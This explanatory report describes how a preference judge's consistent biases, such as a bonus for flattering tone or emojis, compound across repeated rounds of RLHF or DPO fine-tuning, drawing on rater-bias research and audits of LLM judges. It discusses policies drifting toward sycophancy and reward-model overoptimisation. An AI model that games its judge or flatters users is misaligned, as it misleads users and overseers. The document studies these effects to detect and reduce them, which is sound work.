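# How a judge's consistent biases grow over repeated rounds of preference fine-tuning

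## Judges, preference pairs and repeated rounds of fine-tuning

After its initial training, a language model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called fine-tuning, much of which uses comparisons. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a person or another model picks the best one, and an update makes similar answers more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), even when no human does the picking. Comparisons are popular because a good answer is hard to define in advance but fairly easy to recognise next to a worse one.

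Developers then repeat the cycle with the updated model, so a judge's consistent errors can accumulate. If the judge favours long answers, or answers that agree with the user, it pushes the model in the same direction every round, and each round starts from the model the previous one produced.

In this report, the policy is the language model being trained. The judge scores or compares the policy's answers. It can be a human rater, an ordinary language model prompted to grade them, or a reward model, which is a language model retrained to output a single number for each answer. A round is one cycle of sampling answers, judging them and training the policy on the result.

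### One prompt, one round

Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and asks whether it is ready to send. The policy samples four answers, which differ because sampling is random. The judge grades each one out of 5 three times, and the averages are 4.3, 3.7, 3.3 and 2.0. The top and bottom answers become a preference pair, with the top one marked as better, and the middle two are dropped. Training then raises the probability of the 4.3 answer relative to the 2.0 answer. The same thing happens for thousands of other prompts.

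The scores above are invented, but the procedure is from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). They sampled four answers per prompt, graded each answer three times, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and discarded prompts where the two scores tied. One round used 3,964 such pairs and the next used 6,942. Meta used human judges for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how annotators compared two answers from two different models and rated how strongly they preferred one on a four-level scale. Meta trained only on pairs from the top two levels.

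A preference pair records which answer won but not why. If the 4.3 answer won because it opened by praising the letter, the pair looks the same as if it had won for giving better advice.

### From scores to preference probabilities

Most of the mathematics rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Give each answer a score r. The probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B is then

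P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 62% chance if the gap is half a point, 73% if it is one point, and 88% if it is two. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. A judge that is equally harsh on everything, which the literature on human raters calls severity, therefore doesn't affect the preference pairs, but a judge that gives a bonus for one particular feature does.

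The formula is easier to handle in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), because the log-odds of A beating B are simply r_A − r_B. A bonus of half a point for A adds 0.5 to the log-odds, whatever they were before. The same bonus changes the probability by different amounts, raising 50% to 62% but 88% only to 92%.

Developers also use the formula in reverse, to build reward models. They adjust the model's parameters to minimise the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected) over a set of labelled pairs. This widens the score gap in the direction of the labels, so the scores come to reflect whatever the labellers consistently liked.

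### The penalised objective

Given a judge's scores, the obvious move is to train the policy to score as high as possible. Nobody does quite that, because a reward model is only accurate near the kind of answers it was trained on. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this training:

maximise: expected reward − β × distance from the reference model

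The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. Here π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives the same answer. A larger β allows less change.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

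π_ref × e^(r/β)

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by half a point, the ideal policy produces the higher-scoring one about 1.6 times as often as the other at β = 1, and 148 times as often at β = 0.1. A real training run may stop well short of that ideal. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the scores. The Llama 3 team and Yuan and colleagues both set β to 0.1. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set it to 0.0001, but they used a different algorithm and a different source of scores, so the two values cannot be compared directly.

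There are two common ways to optimise the objective. The older one trains a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the penalty and shifts the policy slightly towards the answers that then score higher. The classic algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a lot of memory. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts how much reward to expect.

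Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the DeepSeekMath project, removes the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. *OR Else* (2026) explains that an answer above the mean counts as a positive example and one below it as a negative example. If the judge gives flattery a bonus, one flattering answer among several plain ones therefore gets the full benefit of it.

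Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Turn the exact solution around and the score of an answer equals β × log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only differences between answers to the same prompt, so the awkward extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that can be computed straight from preference pairs:

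loss = −log σ( β log(π/π_ref) for the chosen answer − β log(π/π_ref) for the rejected answer )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the same curve as in Bradley-Terry. The policy's probabilities take the place of the scores. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the change is larger when the policy's implied scores still rank the pair incorrectly. DPO is simpler to run, but it doesn't protect against a biased judge, because a consistent preference in the labels becomes part of the implied reward just as it would become part of a reward model.

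In each round of iterated DPO, the current policy writes new answers, a judge selects the best and worst, and a new DPO step follows, typically on a fresh slice of the prompts. According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the policy from one round usually becomes the reference model for the next. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves within a round but not how far it moves in total, and any error the policy has already learned is part of the new starting point. Other developers keep the original reference model throughout, or use a moving average of past versions.

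### Three kinds of loop

Rounds differ most in what happens to the judge between them.

The simplest arrangement is a fixed, separate judge. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) fitted a preference model once, on an existing dataset, and used it to label new answers from the policy in each of three rounds. Such a judge has the same biases in every round.

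In other loops, the developers retrain the judge each round on fresh labels. Wolf and colleagues describe an algorithm in which the latest policy writes pairs of answers, a labeller marks the better answer in each pair, a new reward model learns from the labels, and the policy trains against that reward model. The developer has to decide whether to keep the old labels, whether to combine the new reward model with earlier ones, and whether the policy should continue from its last version or start over. Retraining can remove errors peculiar to one reward model, but not a taste that the labellers hold, because every new batch of labels reflects it.

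In the remaining arrangement, the policy grades its own answers. Yuan and colleagues built their loop this way, arguing that a frozen reward model limits how far training can go, whereas a policy that improves might also become a better judge. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) also describes a self-judging method, in which the model rebuilds its preference pairs from its own judgements over several passes to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Because the judge and policy share the same weights in a self-judging loop, training that changes the biases of one may also change those of the other.

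### Why run more than one round

Developers repeat preference fine-tuning mainly because reward models become outdated. A reward model learns from answers by one version of the policy, but training then changes the policy, and the new answers no longer resemble those in the reward model's training data. Wolf and colleagues describe repeated rounds as the remedy for this mismatch.

The reward models for Meta's social chatbots quickly became less accurate on new data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents 15 successive versions of the model behind user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, starting in January 2024. In each cycle the team collected recent conversations, had annotators rank alternative replies, retrained the reward models and then trained a new policy. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5%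 of comparisons from the September batch, but on only 56% to 58% of those from the October, November and December batches, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the December data raised accuracy on that month's batch to 74%. Training on prompts from conversations with the latest model, instead of older models, also raised the team's measure of engagement depth by 10.6%.

Repeated rounds can also improve a model without any new human labels. Zhang and colleagues gave one-round DPO and three-round DPO the same initial data, and the three-round version performed better at both model sizes they tried. They attribute part of the advantage to the separate preference model used as the judge, whose scores for new answers were more accurate than those implied by the policy itself. If they are right, much of what the policy gains from the extra rounds comes from the judge, and the policy picks up the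 judge's faults in the same process.

Lambert reports that as of 2026, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of fine-tuning. Some newer recipes train specialist models side by side and merge them, which reduces the number of successive versions, but training in successive rounds is still common.

Both of Meta's accounts include possible examples of the trouble this can cause. The Llama 3 team found too many emojis and exclamation marks in the data from early rounds and wrote rules to filter them. In the chatbot project, the share of replies with emojis rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and the team changed its annotation guidelines and data mix to bring it down. Neither account isolates the cause, so these cases don't prove that a judge's bias was responsible. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) calls repeated preference training a plausible way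 for a bias to grow, because if users consistently favour sycophancy or emotional warmth, each update moves the model further towards it.

### Systematic bias and noise

Judges make two kinds of error. Noise varies randomly from one judgment to the next, while systematic bias shifts judgments in the same direction whenever a given feature appears.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in which both are equally useful and one flatters the user. If the judge's errors are random, it picks the flattering answer about 50 times, give or take 5. If it adds half a point for flattery, it picks that answer about 62 times. Random errors could produce nearly the same count in a sample this small, but not in 10,000 pairs, where a judge with random errors picks the flattering answer about 5,000 times, give or take 50, and the biased judge picks it about 6,200 times. More data reduces the noise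 from 5 percentage points to half a percentage point but leaves the bias at about 12 percentage points. More rounds of fine-tuning have much the same effect, because new random errors partly cancel earlier ones, while the half-point bonus favors flattery in every round.

Noise still blurs real differences in quality and slows learning, and if a round is small, its leftover errors can pass into the next reference model. But training can work despite a surprising amount of noise. Nie and colleagues had three annotators label the same pairs, then trained one reward model only on unanimous verdicts and another on a single randomly chosen label per pair. On test pairs with unanimous verdicts, the first model scored 70.9% and the second 71.0%, up from 66.8% before training. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks with a factual right answer may need stricter labels.

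Agreement between judges is a sign of low noise, but judges can agree because they share a bias. Three annotators who all like emojis will all choose the reply with emojis. Averaging three gradings from one judge model, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces noise in the score but does not remove any preference that all three gradings share.

### The running example

The calculations that follow use an example in which 20% of the policy's answers have a flattering tone before the first round. In this example, flattering and plain answers are equally good on average, but the judge overrates the flattering ones by half a point on the Bradley-Terry scale.

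If the policy samples two answers per prompt, then out of 100 pairs, 64 will have two plain answers, 4 will have two flattering answers, and 32 will have one of each. Only the 32 mixed pairs can teach the policy anything about tone. If the answers in each pair are equally good, an unbiased judge would prefer the flattering answer in 16 of the mixed pairs, and the biased judge prefers it in about 20.

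That is a surplus of eight pairs in a hundred, which someone reading a sample of labels could miss. Training on it still changes the policy, so in the second round the share of flattering answers is no longer 20%. The same judge, with the same half-point bonus, is then choosing from a different mix.

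## Severity, halo and drift in human judging panels

Researchers have studied the errors of human raters for about a century, mostly in examinations, workplaces and the armed forces. In 1922 the psychologist Kingsbury sorted these errors into severity, halo and central tendency. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013), a report for the English examinations regulator, still starts from that list.

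Severity is a rater's overall tendency to score lower or higher than other raters on the same work. Halo occurs when a general impression or one noticeable trait affects scores for separate qualities, as when a neat essay earns extra marks for its argument. Central tendency is a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. Later researchers added drift, a change in a rater's standards over time.

In nearly all of this research, the candidates cannot adapt to the rater. A student hands in an essay before anyone marks it, so a harsh rater lowers the mark but doesn't change the essay. Fine-tuning, however, changes a policy to suit its judge. The numbers below therefore measure how large rater biases are and how well panels control them, but not how a bias grows when candidates adapt to it.

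### Halo and the dispute over its harm

Halo got its name from Edward Thorndike's *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), which examined army officers' ratings of their subordinates for qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings for different qualities correlated more strongly than Thorndike believed the qualities themselves could, and the correlations were suspiciously similar to one another. He concluded that the officers had formed an overall opinion of each man and let it influence every score.

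Thorndike's evidence is weakened by his lack of an independent measure of the men. The more intelligent ones may really have been better leaders. Researchers call such a real correlation true halo, and count only the excess over it as error. If two qualities truly correlate at 0.5 and the ratings correlate at 0.67, most of the rated correlation is correct. Without the true figure, we can't tell how much of the 0.67 is error.

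By the early 1990s this problem had undermined much of the research. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, pointed out that the field had no agreed definition of halo. Several studies had even found ratings that were less correlated than the true qualities, a result that Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990), in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, set out to explain. (Random errors lower correlations, so a noisy rater can have a halo that doesn't show.)

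Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, reviewed the evidence for the traditional view that halo is common, is the rater's error, inflates the correlations between scores and does harm. They judged every major part of that view to be wrong or problematic. In one laboratory experiment, reported in *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations*, ratings with more observed halo were more accurate on two measures. A rater who has seen only a few minutes of someone's leadership has little to go on, and if people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, a general impression is useful evidence about each skill.

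Halo also doesn't seem to be a stable trait of the rater. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater, Ratees, or the Specific Behaviors Observed?*, tested whether raters who showed a lot of halo on one occasion did so again on another. When the raters watched different behaviour by the same people, the average stability coefficient was 0.20, and when both the people and the behaviour changed, it was 0.18. Halo was moderately stable only when the raters scored the same performances again.

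Murphy and colleagues asked applied researchers to stop using measures of halo as outcomes until they could separate real error from apparent error. The objection also applies to judges in fine-tuning, where a strong correlation between a judge's scores for helpfulness and accuracy may come from halo or from helpful answers being more accurate. The running example assumes that flattering and plain answers are equally good, which avoids the problem, but an auditor with real answers has to establish that first.

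### How far trained raters differ in severity

Severity is easier to measure, because researchers can compare two raters' scores on similar work. The classic demonstration is *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity on Examination Scores* (Lunz, Wright and Linacre, 1990). In a certification examination, 217 candidates each submitted 15 slides of stained tissue. Eighteen raters graded the slides for cutting, processing and staining, for a maximum of 75 points per candidate. The raters had three hours of training and agreed on the criteria before they started.

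The harshest and most lenient raters were still 2.27 log-odds apart, so for the same slide, the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring grades were nearly ten times greater with the lenient rater. Candidates with the same estimated competence had raw scores ranging from 56 to 64, depending on who graded them.

However, each rater was fairly consistent. Thomas Eckes also found large differences between raters and reasonable consistency within each one in a test of German as a foreign language. This combination is convenient because a constant error can be estimated and removed.

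Other biases depend on who is performing. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging*, found that ski jumping and figure skating judges scored athletes from their own country higher than the other judges did. In ski jumping, other panel members tended to compensate for this, while figure skating judges traded votes. Unlike general harshness, such favouritism can change who wins, so nationality in skating resembles flattery in the running example.

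### The many-facet Rasch model

Lunz and colleagues separated the raters from the candidates with the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre had set out in 1989. Thomas Eckes, in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), defines a facet as any part of the measurement situation that affects scores systematically. The model gives each facet its own term:

log( P(grade k) / P(grade k−1) ) = quality − severity − criterion difficulty − threshold k

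The left side is the log-odds of getting grade k instead of the grade just below it. All the terms on the right are in logits, the unit of log-odds. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same scale, but it has a rival answer where this model has a rater and a grading scale.

- Quality is how good the work is. It is the number that the examiner wants.
- Severity belongs to the rater. A severity of +0.5 lowers the log-odds of every upward step by half a point, and a negative severity raises them.
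- Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to score well on a particular criterion or task. In the tissue examination, this term covered the differences between the 15 slides.
- The threshold is the extra difficulty of one particular step on the scale. Moving from 2 to 3 may be much harder than moving from 1 to 2.

Thresholds show whether raters use the scale as its designers intended. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a collection of social media comments that 11,143 people rated for signs of hate speech. The thresholds for one item, on genocide, were badly calibrated for human raters, so the collection's creators merged its five answers into two. Thresholds can also reveal central tendency, which a single severity figure does not show. If a rater avoids the extremes, the steps into the lowest and highest grades are unusually hard to make.

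### A worked adjustment

Suppose two candidates each write ten answers, and a rater grades each answer from 0 to 3. Both candidates have a quality of 1.0, the criterion difficulty is 0, and the three thresholds are −1, 0 and 1. Candidate A's rater is harsh, with a severity of +0.5, and candidate B's is lenient, with a severity of −0.5.

For the step from 2 to 3, A's log-odds are 1.0 − 0.5 − 0 − 1 = −0.5, so among answers that get either a 2 or a 3, about 38% get the 3. For B the log-odds are +0.5, and the share is 62%. Doing the same for the other steps gives an average grade of 1.88 for A and 2.48 for B. Over ten answers, the expected total is about 19 points out of 30 for A and about 25 for B.

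The adjustment reverses this calculation. A's 19 points would indicate a quality of about 0.5 if they came from a rater of average severity. A's rater was harsher than average by 0.5, so the model adds 0.5 to get 1.0. B's 25 points would indicate 1.5, and subtracting the rater's leniency of 0.5 also gives 1.0. An average rater would have given either candidate about 22 points.

Lunz and colleagues report a real pair much like this one. Two candidates both scored 64 out of 75, but one had raters with an average severity of +0.15 and the other had raters with an average of −0.67. After adjustment, their qualities were 1.67 and 0.85, a gap of 0.82 that comes entirely from the raters. The gap's standard error was 0.48, so chance could explain the difference for this single pair. The evidence that raters differed comes from the whole panel, where severity varied far more than estimation error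 could produce.

### Why raters must overlap

The adjustment requires each rater's severity, which must be estimated from the same scores. This is impossible if each rater marks a separate set of candidates and nothing else is known about them. If one rater's candidates average 19 points and another's average 25, the first rater may be harsher or may have had weaker candidates. Adding one logit to both the first rater's severity and the quality of all that rater's candidates leaves the model's predicted grades unchanged, so the data cannot be used to choose between the two explanations.

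If two raters grade the same essay and one scores it lower, the essay's quality cannot be the reason. A single essay gives only a noisy estimate of how much harsher one rater is, so raters need a fair number of essays in common. Not every pair has to share essays. If the first rater shares essays with the second, and the second shares others with the third, all three can be placed on one scale.

No slide in the tissue examination was graded twice. The organisers divided each candidate's slides into three sets of five and gave each set to a different rater. They rotated the raters so that each one shared at least one candidate with every other rater and eventually graded all 15 slide types. This linked the raters through the candidates, on the assumption that a candidate's general competence carries over from one set of slides to the next.

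*Rating, Judges and Fairness*, a guide from the Rasch research community, lists other ways to create links, such as changing the pairings of raters or having everyone grade a few benchmark essays. Where there are no links, it suggests assigning candidates to raters at random. The groups should then be about equally good on average, so a difference between raters' average scores reflects severity. This works better with large batches. Candidate quality in the tissue examination had a standard deviation of 0.74 logits, so the average quality of 100 random candidates would be uncertain by about 0.07 logits, and that of ten candidates by about 0.23.

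Baird and colleagues wanted to know whether some teams of examiners were harsher than others. They could not answer this with the Rasch model because each examiner belonged to only one team, which left the teams without the links the model needs to compare them.

### Where the adjustment fails

The basic model assumes that each rater is equally severe towards everyone and on every criterion. When that is false, subtracting one severity value per rater removes only part of the error. Researchers can add a term for how a particular rater treats a particular group or kind of answer, such as compatriots or flattering answers. This term matters most for preference fine-tuning, because a rater's overall severity cancels out when they compare two answers.

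Checks of fit can show that the assumption fails. Baird and colleagues applied the model to three years of English geography and psychology examinations and found large differences between examiners, but an unusually high proportion of candidates did not fit the model. They suspected that interactions between examiners, candidates and questions were the cause. The same checks flagged a rater in the tissue examination whose grades were too predictable because the rater had used only two of the four grades for staining.

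A more basic limit is that the model compares raters with one another. If every rater on the panel likes neat handwriting, neat essays get a higher estimated quality and no rater looks unusual. Finding a shared bias requires outside evidence, such as trusted scores or pairs of essays that differ only in their handwriting. This limit matters more now that researchers apply the model to LLM judges, as in the work of Sachdeva and Boudol and in Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026).

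### Generalizability theory

The Rasch model estimates the severity of each rater. Generalizability theory answers a broader question, which is how much of the variation in scores comes from raters at all, and how much would remain with more raters or more questions. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972. It splits the variance of the scores into parts:

score variance = candidates + questions + raters + interactions + residual

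An interaction is a difference in scores that appears only for particular combinations, such as when a candidate does unusually well on certain questions or a rater is unusually harsh on certain candidates. The residual is the variation that remains.

Baird and colleagues describe a study by Johnson and Johnson in which 40 examiners each marked three history essays by each of 30 candidates. Because every examiner marked every essay, the sources of variance in the marks are easy to separate. The candidates accounted for just over 60% of the variance and the interaction of candidates with questions for just over 15%. The examiners' overall severity accounted for 5%, the questions for 3%, and each of the two interactions involving examiners for 2%. The residual was at most 13%.

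These shares allow a forecast of reliability, the proportion of variance in final scores that reflects real differences between candidates. Averaging over several questions shrinks the parts that vary by question. With one examiner and three questions, the rounded shares give

60 / (60 + 2 + 15/3 + 13/3) ≈ 0.84

where the 2 is the interaction of examiners with candidates. Johnson and Johnson's own figure was 0.86, and rounding probably accounts for the difference. They predicted that doubling the number of questions to six would raise it to 0.91. On the rounded shares, using two examiners instead gives only about 0.88, although it requires the same amount of marking. The main trouble was that three questions are a small sample of what a candidate knows.

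*Estimation of inter-rater reliability* (2013), based on examinations by the English exam board OCR, reports a similar result. On short exam papers, candidates were more likely to keep their grade if a different examiner marked their work than if they took a different but equivalent test. This was less clear for long papers.

The sum above excludes the 5% for severity because an examiner who is equally harsh on all candidates does not change their ranking. In most real examinations, different examiners mark different candidates, so severity does affect the ranking. Adding the 5% to the denominator lowers the reliability from about 0.84 to 0.79.

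Like the Rasch model, this method cannot detect a bias that all the raters share. If all 40 examiners had rewarded neat handwriting, the method would have counted the extra marks in the 60% it attributed to candidates, making the examination look more reliable.

### Drift during marking and between years

A rater's severity can be removed from scores only if it stays stable long enough to be measured. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguished between a rater's gradual departure from agreed standards within a session and differences between sessions. Most later studies examine one or the other, and their findings differ on the direction of change.

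Baird and colleagues summarise several studies of how raters' severity changes over time. Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed raters for a week as they marked writing by 8,285 primary school pupils. Nine raters became harsher and one became more lenient. Pinot de Moira and colleagues (2002) studied 78 raters over several weeks and found that they were slightly harsher at the end than at the beginning. Myford and Wolfe (2009) gave 101 raters a series of 28 check essays. Only a small proportion changed significantly, some in each direction, and usually the change appeared at a single check rather than as part of a trend.

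*Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) estimated raters' severity in five successive periods of essay marking and found that raters moved towards the panel's mean. This makes raters agree more, but it makes them more accurate only if the mean is right. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011), a study of national curriculum tests, found no overall direction of drift, although individual raters varied a lot from one time to another.

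Average changes in severity are small when measured in marks. *Changes in the severity of marking as a function of number of scripts marked* (2009) covers a national writing test for which an expert panel had set the correct marks. On the shorter task, new examiners started 0.9 of a mark too harsh and experienced ones 0.4. By the fifth check, new examiners had become more lenient by half a mark and experienced ones by a quarter, which brought both groups closer to the correct marks. The examiners knew they could lose their jobs over these checks, so they may have marked more carefully than usual.

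Results over several years are just as mixed. Most of the graders in Lunz's *An Example of Grader Consistency using the Multi-Facet Model* kept the same severity from one examination to the next. But *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which covers a national English examination from 2002 to 2014, reports that individual raters were not stable and were difficult to predict from one year to the next. Baird and colleagues found moderate correlations between years for their geography examiners and no significant ones for psychology. According to Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, the combined drift in one large programme moved students' results by less than one point, on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points. The company scores tests commercially, so it has an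 interest in that conclusion, but the academic studies of average drift also report small effects.

These findings probably mean that individual raters' severity drifts a good deal, while panels stay mostly stable because their members drift in different directions. A rater's severity estimated last year is therefore a weak basis for adjusting this year's scores. The stability of human panels also depends on having many separate raters, and a training loop with a single judge model has no other raters to offset its drift.

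### What panels do about these effects

The usual first step is training. Examiners discuss the marking criteria, mark sample answers and compare their marks with those of a senior examiner. Training is necessary because raters need to know what to look for, but it does not make them interchangeable. The raters in the tissue examination had just completed their training. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) cites research in which strong rater effects persisted despite strict quality control. The format of the training seems to matter little. In *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face Training*, Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers found no clear difference in rating quality between online and face-to-face training, though online training was considerably faster.

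Training can also give a whole group the same bias. Baird and colleagues cite earlier work in which examiners' training group affected how severely they later marked, even though a central examiner supplied the correct marks for the check scripts. *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effect* mentions a similar case from Hoskens and Wilson, in which one team was significantly harsher than the others.

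Common scripts are a better check because they show how raters mark after training. In the English examinations that Baird and colleagues studied, the system gave examiners some answers that the principal examiner had already marked, without identifying them. If an examiner's mark differed enough from the principal examiner's, the team leader intervened. This added little marking, since such answers made up less than 0.2% of the total in 2011. That was enough to catch an examiner whose marking was badly wrong, but Baird and colleagues judged the samples too small and unrepresentative to estimate the examination's reliability.

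To detect drift between years, examiners can rescore a sample of old answers alongside the new ones. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) study statistics for this in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. Correcting drift is harder than detecting it. Hoskens and Wilson gave team leaders ongoing feedback on how severe their raters were and planned to compare the results with a control condition. The comparison failed, probably because the leaders let the two conditions mix, so we can't tell from the study whether feedback works.

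The simplest way to reduce halo is to separate the judgments. The system typically gave the English examiners a succession of randomly allocated answers to one question from different candidates, so a brilliant first answer couldn't raise the mark for the same candidate's second answer. Halo can still occur within a single answer, where good style may raise the mark for content.

Double marking reduces errors specific to one rater. If two raters work independently and their errors are unrelated, averaging their marks halves the variance of the error, though any shared bias remains. The second rater also has to mark without seeing the first rater's mark. In the English system in 2011, team leaders re-marked about 10% of the geography answers and 6% of the psychology answers, but they could see the first examiner's mark. Earlier research that Baird and colleagues cite found that the two marks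 differed significantly less when supervisors could see the original, so part of the agreement in such checks comes from seeing the first mark.

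## Measuring a judge model's biases before training

A developer can test a judge model far more thoroughly than an examination board can test an examiner. A dozen models can each score the same thousand answers several times, so comparing them doesn't depend on a scheme of overlapping assignments. An audit that uses this advantage has four steps:

1. Collect an anchor set, meaning answers like those the policy will write, each with trusted scores from at least two people who worked independently.
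2. Have every candidate judge score every answer at least three times, with the prompt and settings planned for training.
3. Estimate each judge's severity, consistency and halo from those scores.
4. Test for feature biases with pairs of answers that differ in one feature only, such as length or tone.

Two people don't agree perfectly, so the second human score sets a fair standard for the judge. It also helps expose false patterns caused by human error.

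Each scoring has to be a separate call that includes no earlier scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a note saying that the text was a revision and giving its earlier score, which was actually a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw the note, by 0.41 of a point for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers tested a warning to disregard the note with one model on one task, and it did not reduce the effect on scores. A warning did improve accuracy in a separate classification test on industry data.

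A judge's biases also depend on its prompt. When Sunkavalli asked judges for one overall score instead of five separate ones, some became harsher, by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, and others became more lenient. An audit that uses a different prompt from the training run may therefore measure different biases from those the judge has during training.

### An audit of twelve judges

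Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance, then carried out the first three steps on 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination, scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English school essays, each with scores from two trained raters. Twelve judges from four providers scored the Portuguese essays three times each. One judge's provider withdrew it partway through, so eleven scored the English essays. The project took about 110,000 calls and cost about $460.

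On the Portuguese essays, the average score Llama 3.3 70B gave was 30 points above the human average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points. Yet all twelve judges had correlations with the human scores between .47 and .56. Adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would not have noticed the difference.

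Trained human raters differ much less in severity than the judges do. On the English essays, the two human raters' average scores differed by at most about 1% of the scoring range, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges' averages was 15% to 33% of it. This gap tends to be wider among eleven raters than between two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

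Severity did not clearly affect which judge looked best. Sunkavalli removed the effect of each judge's severity from its scores and ranked the judges again by their agreement with human scores. Any changes in the ranking were small enough to be due to chance, but the test could detect only large changes, so severity may still have a smaller effect.

Severity changed between versions of a judge in all five comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points harsher than version 4.5, which was 45 points more lenient than version 4. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than its predecessor, Llama 4 Maverick was 71 points harsher than Llama 3.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 was 19 points harsher than Opus 4.5. Agreement with humans also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would shift. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so changes in its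 software may account for part of the shifts. An audit covers only one version of a judge, and the developer should record which one. Rescoring as few as 20 essays was enough to catch most of these shifts.

### Consistency is not accuracy

Nine of Sunkavalli's judges needed one call per essay to reach a consistency of .80, and the other three needed two. But consistent judges were not necessarily accurate. Sunkavalli compared each judge's typical error on the English essays with the typical difference between the two human raters. The best judge's error was smaller than that difference on one of the four essay sets and larger on the other three.

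The variance of the Portuguese scores helps to explain why repeated scoring does so little. About 60% came from the essays and their prompts, 17% from differences in severity between judges, 14% from particular judges scoring particular essays unusually high or low, and 8% from differences between repeated scorings. Averaging repeated scorings reduces only the 8%, so even an unlimited number would remove only about a fifth of the variance that comes from the judges.

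The 14% matters most for preference pairs. A judge's severity affects both essays in a pair equally and cancels out, but a bias toward one kind of essay can still change which essay wins. The 14% excludes any bias that all twelve judges shared.

A pairwise judge, which compares two answers, can be consistent because it repeats the same error. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 such judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, close to the maximum of 1, but it was also the most position-biased judge in the study. Its choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split between the first and second positions.

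Raw agreement rates need similar care. Norman and colleagues report that judges agreeing with people on about 85% of comparisons had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third, but with that much chance agreement, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their percentages leave out comparisons that people called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. An auditor should report raw agreement and kappa on the same set of comparisons.

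### Halo depends on the comparison

Sunkavalli measured halo by fitting the Rasch model and checking whether a judge's leftover errors on separate criteria were correlated. In the planned comparison, judges seemed to have more halo than people. The average correlation was .26 for judges on the Portuguese essays and .15 for trained raters on the English ones, a difference that barely passed the threshold set in advance.

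But the judges and people had scored different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli had the judges score two of the English essay sets on the human raters' own criteria and fitted the judges and people together. The result reversed, with the median judge showing less halo than either person on both sets. The median judge had a halo of .19 on one set, compared with .36 and .47 for the two people, and .37 on the other, compared with .53 and .59.

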